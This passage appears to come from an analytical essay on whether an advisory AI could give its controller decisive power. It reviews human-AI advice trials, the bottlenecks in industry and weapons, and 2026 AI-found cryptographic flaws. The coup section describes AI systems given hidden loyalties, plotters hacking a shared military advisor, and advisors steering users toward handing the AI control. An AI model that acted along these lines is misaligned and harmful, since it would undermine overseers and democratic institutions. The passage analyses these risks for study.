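The AI alone often did even better than the novices using it. On one test, the AI scored 49 percent, experts scored 33, and novices using the AI scored 25. On another, the novices and the AI both scored 41 percent. The clearest exception was a general test of very hard questions, on which novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21. But a few participants found questions from that test online, so this result is doubtful.

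Most novices with AI tried to check its answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred to it more tended to score better. The novices were badly overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. People without AI were right about 35 percent of the time when they felt certain, so the AI somewhat improved people's judgement of their own answers.

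*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a real laboratory. The 153 novices used either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, over 39 four-hour sessions in eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

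The difference is far too small to show that AI did harm, and the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis done afterwards estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

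The advice failed partly because of the models and partly because of how people used them. The models often gave wrong answers on one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Four in ten people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone than by reading. Using the AI more didn't predict success on the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this.

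Both trials used models from the same period, so progress in AI can't explain why their results differed. Advice helped a lot when the task was to find an answer, and much less, if at all, when people also had to do something difficult with their hands.

### Which advice people follow

Running a business is closer to a ruler's work than answering test questions is, because the problems are open-ended and the owner decides which advice to use. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, half of whom received a business advisor based on GPT-4 on WhatsApp. According to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80 percent of the owners had never used a generative AI tool.

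The AI advisor had no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the advisor, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15 percent better. The two groups differed in which advice they chose to carry out, but did not seem to ask different questions or receive different advice.

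The experiment used a 2023 model, and most of the users were new to AI, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what it would be today. The reason for the difference is more likely to last, because when an advisor offers several suggestions, someone still has to choose among them. A controller with good judgement would gain more from the same advice, and one with bad judgement might end up worse off even with an excellent advisor.

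People may also fail to see where AI could help them. In *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, researchers told some firms how others had reorganised their work around AI. Those firms found 44 percent more uses for AI. A controller could collect such examples too, but they wouldn't include the most valuable use if no one had thought of it yet.

### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

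In most of these trials, human experts could have given the same advice. Chess allows a test with a teacher that is clearly better than any human, DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to teach some of what AlphaZero had learned to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of the world rankings.

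Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that accompanied particular plans. They kept patterns that seemed to be missing from human games and that another AI could learn from examples, then found chess positions that illustrated each one. Grandmasters chose moves in some of these positions, saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and the continuations it had calculated, and then chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same ideas.

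| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw 12 to 16 positions per round, so these percentages amount to 13 matches out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. All four improved, but there was no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the second set of positions may have been easier. Even so, some of the world's best players seem to have learned something new from a few examples without explanation.

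The grandmasters still missed more than half of the moves. In their notes, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then played another one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players preferred strategies they knew. One of AlphaZero's ideas was to give up material, such as a pawn, for more space on the board. One grandmaster found a move of this kind before the lesson but missed another after it.

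The experiment shows that people can learn some superhuman knowledge, but the selection favoured ideas that were easy to teach, and the students were exceptional. The students also faced a harder task than a controller's staff would. A player who could consult AlphaZero during a game could just play its moves without learning its ideas.

### A lasting bottleneck or a matter of skill

One reading of these trials is that people will always waste much of a good advisor's ability. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations in the earlier meta-analysis and 0.35 in the one on generative AI. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the shortfall may not have grown, but it shows no sign of disappearing. It could also grow simply because AI improves faster than people do. If staff close 70 percent of the gap between themselves and the AI, they end up about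 5 points behind it when they start 17 points behind, and 15 points behind when they start 50 behind.

The other reading is that people in these experiments had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice. Only ten of the papers included any feedback on whether participants had been right.

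When people received feedback as well as the AI's explanations, the person and AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the uncertainty range includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, they fell short by 0.31. None of the studies randomly assigned who got feedback, so some other difference between the studies may explain the gap. But the result makes sense, because people who never find out when the AI was wrong can't learn when to overrule it.

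The second reading fits the trials with doctors better, since a new way of using much the same model closed far more of the gap. It also fits a motivated controller, who could train people for months, keep the best and pay them for results, whereas many of the biology novices earned an hourly wage with no reward for right answers. Expertise alone would not be enough. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) notes that experts gain most from AI in some studies, while in others it slows professional programmers down and gives experts more work to review.

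But training depends on feedback, and strategic decisions provide little of it. Nobody can practise on thirty wars, so the first interpretation may hold for such decisions no matter how hard the staff work.

Bostrom's claim would not be refuted even if people with AI advice always did worse than the AI alone. The skin doctors did worse than their AI, but they would have had a large lead over doctors without one. A controller with exclusive access needs that kind of lead, and a far better advisor could provide it even if its users wasted a third of what it offered. That waste could, however, make the controller lose to a rival who had an equally good AI and simply did what it recommended.

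The trials can't show how large a lead an AI advisor would give its controller, because they mostly used problems that human experts had already solved, so that the answers could be scored. An advisor capable of giving its controller a decisive strategic advantage would give advice that nobody could score in advance. If users often made its answers worse, delegating decisions to the AI would avoid that loss, but nobody would be checking for wrong advice.

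## Turning advice into power through people and industry

A weapon design gives its owner no power until people have paid for the weapon, built it and learned to use it. Premise 4 requires that they can do this before rivals catch up or step in. Most of the trials of AI advice didn't test this, because their tasks ended once someone gave an answer. The laboratory trial with biology novices came closest to testing it, and the advice made no clear difference.

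### From an answer to a weapon

The atomic bomb shows how long it can take to act on advice. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls told the British government that an atomic bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. The United States dropped one on Hiroshima 65 months later. An AI advisor would have shortened some of the steps much more than others.

The Frisch-Peierls memorandum argued in March 1940 that an atomic bomb was feasible, but President Roosevelt didn't back a large effort until October 1941, 19 months later. A British committee took until July 1941 to endorse the idea. It sent its findings to Washington, where Lyman Briggs, chair of the American uranium committee, put them in his safe without showing them to his colleagues. The memorandum was short and its main conclusion was right, so the delay came from officials who didn't know whether to believe it or didn't read it.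 An advisor with a long record of being right might have saved most of those months.

Money was a smaller obstacle once Roosevelt had agreed. The project cost about $2 billion, and he kept its purpose from most of Congress. Only about 4 percent of the money went to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, while more than 80 percent went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made the uranium-235 and plutonium. If an oracle had supplied a finished design in 1942, most of the work would still have remained.

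The advisor could have helped with manufacture by saying which kind of plant to build. The Americans built three kinds to separate uranium-235 because nobody knew which would work best. Construction of the first large plant began in February 1943, and the project did not have enough uranium-235 for one bomb until July 1945. Better advice might have removed some of those 29 months, but workers would still have had to build and run the plants.

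Knowledge prevents the most wasted effort in testing. Until July 1944, Los Alamos was working on a plutonium bomb design that could never have worked, because plutonium from reactors contains too much of an isotope that splits spontaneously. A good advisor might have predicted this. A shorter training course for the aircrews would not have made the bomb available sooner, because they began training in December 1944, while the plants were still running.

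A controller who understands this can ask the advisor for the best weapon that existing factories could produce within six months, rather than the best possible weapon. That might be a new guidance program for drones the army already has, or a way to exploit a flaw in the software of a rival's air defences, which needs no factory. This restriction probably rules out the most powerful weapons, though nobody knows how much weaker the remaining ones would be. Premise 4 is easy to satisfy for software but hard for anything that needs a new industry, as the atomic bomb did.

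### Ideas that wait for a laboratory

Some scientists who use AI already report that they get ideas faster than they can test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

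*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, also reports that the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research for 44 percent of the scientists over two years. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 88 percent spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and nearly half spent more than a quarter.

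These are scientists' own impressions, and a growing backlog doesn't mean that discovery has slowed down, since a laboratory may be testing ideas as fast as ever but have more of them. Having more ideas can help. A laboratory with time for ten experiments should do better choosing from a thousand ideas than from twenty, provided it can tell which are promising. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help rank them, and *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that it can also improve the design of the next experiment. The evidence on ranking is less encouraging so far, since even the best model that Baig and colleagues tested was poor at evaluating research proposals.

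Scientists may also be using AI in ways that couldn't speed up experiments much. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. They warn that faster reading and writing may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks stay slow. A government that reorganised its weapons laboratories around an advisor would presumably gain more, but it would still need test ranges, and the advisor couldn't supply more of them.

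### What AI direction could add to industry

More factories would help, and so would getting more out of existing ones. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold before robots take over the work. In this first stage, people still do the manual labour, wearing phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI can watch them and tell each of them how to work better. The AI also redesigns whole production lines and keeps large projects coordinated as plans change. This is strictly advice, though it is close to the case of a general whose officers carry out the AI's orders line by line.

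The estimate multiplies three gains.

| Source of the gain | Size | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times | Firms two standard deviations above average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work |

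The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. They call their paper a rough research note, and the number does look high. Firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the first two gains probably counts some of the same improvement twice. Productive firms also tend to have better equipment, which advice can't supply. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this only roughly, by comparing average firms with firms two standard deviations above average, instead of three. Doubling the workforce won't double tank production without more steel and electricity, although a night shift can use the day shift's machines. If each gain were only a factor of 1.5, output would rise by a factor of about 3.4.

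Even a true tenfold rise in output would help a controller much more if it already had a large share of world production. If nobody else's output grew, a country that makes a quarter of the world's goods would end up making about 77 percent of them, while a company that makes 1 percent would end up making about 9 percent. So a large state might come close to industrial dominance through advice alone, but a company would need something besides advice.

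How fast this could happen depends on people. Davidson and Hadshar think the change could in principle be quick, because it requires no new machines, but they expect regulation and the limits of human adaptability to slow it. Few workers would want to wear a camera so that an AI can correct them all day. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in this kind of growth. Being able to make people wear the camera could well be part of that advantage.

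The next stage is factories in which AI-directed robots build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, and Davidson and Hadshar tentatively guess that self-replicating robots could at first double in about a year. Growth at that rate would soon exceed anything human workers could do. But an AI that runs the robots is no longer an advisor, so a controller who uses AI only for advice would miss the later and larger part of the growth.

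### Which routes to a coup need only advice

A controller who can't build an army might take over a state that has one. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group, or even one person, could do this with AI that surpasses the best human experts. The report identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leaders alone. Someone, most likely the head of an AI company, could give AI systems a secret loyalty that testing fails to find. A few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapon design.

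The first two dangers involve AI systems that act, so an advisory AI could contribute only by helping someone create those systems. For example, a head of state could ask it how to get loyal systems accepted by the armed forces. Exclusive access is different because much of what it offers is knowledge. The table sorts the report's main mechanisms by what they require.

| Mechanism | What it requires |
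|---|---|
| Planning how to weaken courts and legislatures, forming alliances, finding legal loopholes | Advice |
| Propaganda and election messages | Advice, and people to spread it |
| Designing better weapons | Advice, and the people and factories to make them |
| Hacking military networks | Advice for a few targets, probably agents for many at once |
| Watching the whole population and prosecuting opponents selectively | Machines doing the work of officials |
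| Building a private army in secret | Machines doing the work of factory workers and soldiers |
| Holding power after most people stop cooperating | Machines in place of soldiers, officials and much of the workforce |

Advice is most useful to someone who already holds office. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on their power one at a time, often by legal means, and officials carry out each step because it looks like ordinary government. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives Venezuela as an example and says that mature democracies resist military coups much better than executive coups. The leader and the institutions compete largely by political manoeuvre, so an advisor that only one side can consult could change the outcome. The limits on political forecasting matter less to a leader who takes one step at a time.

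In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers in an army rely on the same AI for strategic advice. A few plotters hack it and make it tell all the officers at once that a coup has already happened and that the rest of the military supports it. The AI is still only an advisor, but controlling it gives the plotters power because thousands of people trust what it tells them. This could work only if one system had become dominant and the officers had no quick way to check with each other.

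Either kind of coup wins control of only one country. Forethought argues that this could lead to world domination, because a country far ahead in AI might soon be able to dominate the others, and whoever seized that country would inherit its lead.

### People who refuse, leak or delay

As long as people carry out the advice, each of them can refuse, warn someone or work slowly. Even a controller who delegates every decision to the advisor, which is often the best choice in Dessein's model, can't make thousands of subordinates do the same. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers held back, enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down, and the president lifted it about six hours after announcing it. Davidson describes a slower case in Ghana, where a military government gave up power because so many parts of society would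 no longer cooperate with it.

But Forethought also counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out by people. In 1969 about 70 Libyan officers and soldiers, mostly from the signal corps, overthrew their king in a few hours while he was abroad, with almost no bloodshed. Human refusal therefore does not reliably prevent a small group from taking over a country.

*Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, offers an explanation that Davidson finds fairly convincing. Soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore need to convince each part of the army that the rest has already accepted the coup. They might seize the radio station and announce victory, or gather the generals, declare that everyone in the room has agreed, and wait. Each general fears being the only one to object,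 so nobody speaks, and the silence makes the claim look true. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest did nothing.

Refusal therefore depends less on how many people object than on whether they know that others object too. This makes it a less reliable check on an advisory AI's controller, because the AI could suggest which units to approach, when to move and what to broadcast. The same mechanism protects stable democracies, however. American soldiers expect their colleagues to obey the constitution, so a plotter would have to change that expectation before anyone moved, and clever timing may not be enough.

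Workers can also help with a project without knowing its purpose. Most people on the Manhattan Project did not know they were making a bomb. An advisor would probably be good at dividing a project into parts that all look harmless. This secrecy has limits, because the people at the centre have to know the purpose and can leak it, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did when he passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. Forethought argues that anyone who tried to raise a private army with human labour today would need so many people for so long that the government would notice and stop them.

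People's refusal to cooperate is a serious obstacle for a company or faction that wants to seize power at home, but it would do little to stop a state from gaining a decisive lead over other states, which is the case closest to Bostrom's remark. A government that builds weapons against foreign rivals faces much less resistance because its staff think the work is lawful and protects their country. The physicists at Los Alamos understood what they were building, and some came to hate the idea of using it, but Joseph Rotblat is the only one known to have left for reasons of conscience.

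### When people are the slowest step

Even loyal people are slow, and the essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that anyone who keeps a human in every decision will lose to a rival who doesn't. The argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only part of it. If people account for a share h of the total time, making everything else instant makes the whole process only 1/h times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human supervisor causes half the delay in each decision a share-trading program makes, so improving the program can at most double its speed.

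The human share of decision time also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a decision takes an AI nine seconds and its supervisor one second. Removing the supervisor would save only a tenth of the time. If the AI becomes 100 times as fast, the supervisor's one second makes up 92 percent of the total, and removing the supervisor makes the process about 12 times as fast.

People may eventually make the decisions worse as well as slower. In advanced chess, human players compete with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. Branwen writes that by about 2007, human errors, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that people tend to worsen the performance of an AI that is better than they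 are.

Branwen adds that an agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so it should never do worse than an advisor. This is true if the agent has learned when acting helps and does what its owner wants. Otherwise, it can do damage before anyone notices. In 2012 faulty trading software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes. Branwen describes this as a natural result of firms having too few humans in the loop to step in quickly. Branwen accepts that laws and the fear of such disasters may delay the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

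Some of that pressure might come from the advisor. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks an AI for the best plan that uses the resources they have, those resources include the AI, so the best plan may well be one that the AI carries out. The AI could recommend such a plan just by answering the question accurately, even if it had no desire for power.

Amdahl's law can also support keeping people involved, because removing the human share of the work saves almost no time where that share is small. A week spent approving the plans for that first enrichment plant would have added less than 1 percent to the 29 months it took to build the plant and make the uranium. Growing cells, building ships and testing engines for wear are also limited by slow physical steps, and an agent would have to wait for these just as an advisor's staff would.

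Human speed also matters little when the AI can do all the fast work on a computer. Codreanu told Gamble that researchers in computational fields can test their hypotheses entirely on computers, although they still need computing power and good data. In the Navier–Stokes project, for example, taking a day to read the result would not have delayed the search.

Branwen's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that are frequent, urgent and made outside the computer, such as trades, missile interceptions and the defence of a network under attack. The controller of an advisory AI would probably lose a fast war against a rival with equally good agents, so the strength of the argument depends on how long exclusive access lasts.

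### Armed forces that already use AI advice

Military decision-support systems are a partial test, because they are built to advise. They combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors, suggest targets or plans, and leave the decision to an officer. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps has reported that with one such system, Maven, about 20 people can do targeting work that took about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If that is roughly right, the system has cut the labour needed for this work about a hundredfold, even though people still make the decisions.

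It is less clear how much those people still decide. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay from the US National Defense University, divides military AI into five levels, from systems that gather data to ones that act on their own across complex environments. An advisory system, at the second level, ranks the options and predicts their results, and a human has the final say. But Annett and Giordano warn that the ranking shapes what officers see before they deliberate. In intelligence and surveillance work, they write, early systems narrow the options that people perceive before any human review begins.

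People defer more to an AI's advice when they are in a hurry. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told journalists that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender. The Israeli military says that its analysts examine every target independently. If the officer's account is accurate, Lavender was formally an advisor, but the people who used it had nearly delegated the decision to it.

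Annett and Giordano would require human checkpoints whenever a decision crosses a set escalation threshold, along with records that others can audit. Branwen expects competition to eliminate the delays such checks cause, though an army facing a slower enemy would have time for them.

None of these systems is far better than the best human officers, and armies have reasons to publicise their successes and hide their failures. The systems advise on how to use existing forces. Choosing targets faster uses up missiles faster, but factories take as long as before to replace them.

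## Keeping the lead and withstanding rivals' responses

Once a controller acts on an AI's advice, rivals can respond. Under Premise 5, they must be unable to match the result or counter it before it is too late. How long a lead the controller needs for this depends partly on how fast everyone else is moving.

### How long a lead would have to be

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860 because steamships with iron hulls had arrived. No state ever had a 30-year lead over its contemporaries, so none conquered the world this way. But if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, 30 years of progress would take 0.3 to 3 years, and Kokotajlo thought leads of that length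 were fairly normal in technology. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a world at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo argued that a single project doesn't need more new ideas than the rest of the world combined to keep its lead, because it can use everyone's public ideas as well as the ones it hoards. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas, even if the others together discover far more. He also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research does, because they depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

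He later retracted a key step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks with the time the rival needs to get to where the leader is now. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a lead of 100 ideas lasts a tenth as long.

If both projects keep all their ideas to themselves, the leader stays the same amount of time ahead. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But real projects get most of their ideas from elsewhere. If the leader discovers only 10 percent of its new ideas and takes the rest from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly,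 but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

Suppose a project is three months ahead of its rival when progress becomes ten times as fast. Before the change, everyone gets 90 new ideas a month from public research. The leader adds 10 of its own and the rival adds 8, and both keep these secret. The rival gains 98 ideas a month, so a three-month lead is 294 ideas. After the change, all these rates are ten times as high.

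| Situation | Lead in ideas | Time the rival needs to make it up | Time this would have taken at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 294 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Just after the change | 294 | 9 days | 3 months |
| A year later | 534 | 17 days | 5 months |
| A year later, if the leader discovers 30 percent of its new ideas | 2,934 | nearly 4 months | 30 months |

In the third row, the lead has grown by about 80 percent in ideas but has shrunk from three months to about two and a half weeks. One reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate should depend on ideas instead of time. He answered that it might, and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". The last column measures the lead in ideas, as the reader suggested. By that measure the speed-up does not reduce the lead, but even in the last row the lead is only two and a half years, and the historical argument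 requires 30.

The table keeps every rate constant after the change. In Kokotajlo's model, each idea also speeds up the search for more ideas, so the lead could grow faster than the table shows. A hundredfold speed-up would also help, because a lead that stayed at three months would then equal 25 years of progress at the old pace. But the lead would stay at three months only if the leader learned very little from public research. An ordinary three-month lead therefore seems decisive only under rather extreme assumptions.

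Kokotajlo still thinks that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. He had started from Paul Christiano's forecast of faster progress. Christiano found such an advantage plausible for a major world power but not for a company, though Kokotajlo was imagining a company that first takes over its own government.

An advisory AI could raise the leader's share of new ideas, since the controller decides who sees the answers. OpenAI let competitors see its 722 mathematical manuscripts when it published them in October 2026, but a controller seeking domination would have kept the useful ones secret.

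### How far ahead the leading models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how long the rest of the world waits for a given level of ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared their scores with those of the best models that companies sell access to. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the lead doesn't seem to be growing much.

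The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which would matter more than most subjects to an aspiring ruler. Epoch AI measured it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

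These are leads over people who rely on free models. The lead over the nearest competing laboratory is presumably shorter. But the figures leave out companies' internal models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has published measurements of how well its models predict text they were not trained on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these measurements show a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model.

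Pachocki also gives a good reason not to treat a gap in scores as a gap in knowledge. He says OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to come one after another once it switched to a model above a certain level. Mowshowitz believes this account but doubts that better text prediction was necessarily the cause. Whatever the cause, two models a few months apart may differ completely in what they can discover.

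Benchmarks mostly use questions with known answers, so they don't directly measure a knowledge advantage, which consists of things that rivals don't know. They can also understate how far behind the followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the questions may have ended up in the training data.

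A rival with an equally good model may also lack the computing power for a search as large as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project. A laboratory could be a year ahead on every test without having discovered anything that gives it power. Its advantage depends on whether it knows something specific that its rivals don't, and on how long they will take to find it out.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

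In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that one of the company's models had found ways to weaken two methods used in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages secret and proves who sent them. The findings did not endanger any system in actual use. One of the methods was HAWK, a candidate for a future standard, and its developers withdrew it the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. Because Anthropic had published the weakness, nobody got the chance to exploit it later.

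The next findings were more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said that the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. They had told the government promptly and restricted access to the findings, and they were withholding their methods and the exact dates.

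Rumours had started earlier, partly because of a different set of results. In November, Anthropic privately showed some outside cryptographers its theoretical work on one family of post-quantum methods. According to Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, someone who said he knew of the work from a briefing posted a paper's scrambled title. Somebody had unscrambled it by the next morning, 30 November, and Anthropic published that evening. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a group of cryptographers found no practical break of the standards in use. Some people concluded that the whole alarm had been false.

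They were wrong, because the other findings were still secret. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, called discoveries by AI companies and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat". According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a separate statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both statements can be true if the weaknesses are real but nobody can yet exploit them on a large scale.

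The NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency wanted the companies to confine such work to tightly defined teams that coordinated closely with the NSA. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a new and valid discovery.

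*NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, a Turkish summary of Axios reporting, adds Google to the companies that received the request. According to the summary, the companies had not broken current encryption but thought they might be close to being able to, given enough computing power. It is unclear which companies complied. OpenAI and Anthropic announced no pause on 5 December, and endorsed the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

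### What a sole holder could have gained

If one government had made these discoveries alone, kept them secret and found the computing power to exploit them, it might have read many of its rivals' messages, including old ones. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and new standards can't protect messages already copied. Reading rivals' messages would be especially valuable to a ruler with an AI advisor, because it's much easier to predict what rivals will do after reading what their generals think.

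That is a large advantage, but it falls well short of world domination, because a controller who can read a rival's orders still has to defeat its forces. Rivals who became suspicious could also start switching to replacement methods, which already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had planned to take several years to switch their own systems, now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Slower organisations would stay exposed for longer, and the NSA has told agencies running national security systems to isolate and monitor whatever they can't fix immediately.

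Two competing companies found weaknesses separately, though they haven't said whether they found the same ones. This is probably the best evidence from 2026 against lasting exclusive access, because it suggests that once models are good enough to make a discovery, several laboratories will make it. Both companies are American, however, and a government that controlled them both could have kept the findings to itself until foreign laboratories caught up. If that took six months, the government could have read a great many messages in that time.

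The controller might also have lost its secret to thieves. According to Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or slightly below level three on RAND's five-level security scale. They can withstand ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months. Stealing the model would give a rival more than stealing a single discovery, because the rival could ask the model for the others. If the controller didn't notice the theft, it might go on planning as though it still had exclusive access.

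### Using a secret can give it away

During the Second World War the British, building on Polish work, read many of the messages that Germany enciphered with its Enigma machines. Each time the Allies acted on a message, they risked revealing that they had read it. If a decoded message gave the route of a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, they would often send an aircraft to "find" the convoy before they attacked, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had discovered it. They also let very few commanders see the decoded messages.

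German investigators repeatedly concluded that Enigma was secure, but in February 1942 the Atlantic U-boat fleet still added a fourth rotor to its machines, and the Allies couldn't read its messages for about ten months. An advantage like this can disappear even if the enemy never discovers it. Reading German messages didn't guarantee victory either. In May 1941 the British commander on Crete knew the main points of the German invasion plan in advance and still lost the island.

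If each use of a secret has a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it is still secret after 20 uses is about 36 percent. A careful controller would therefore save it for the occasions that matter most and pass up many smaller opportunities, like a chess cheat with only one or two hints. This caution is unnecessary only if the first use wins outright, because exposure would then come too late to help rivals.

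Even defensive use of a secret can reveal it. Epoch AI reports that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A controller that repairs its own software may therefore show rivals how to attack everyone who hasn't repaired theirs. If it leaves the flaw unrepaired to keep the secret, it stays vulnerable to anyone else who finds the flaw.

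### Sabotage of the leading project

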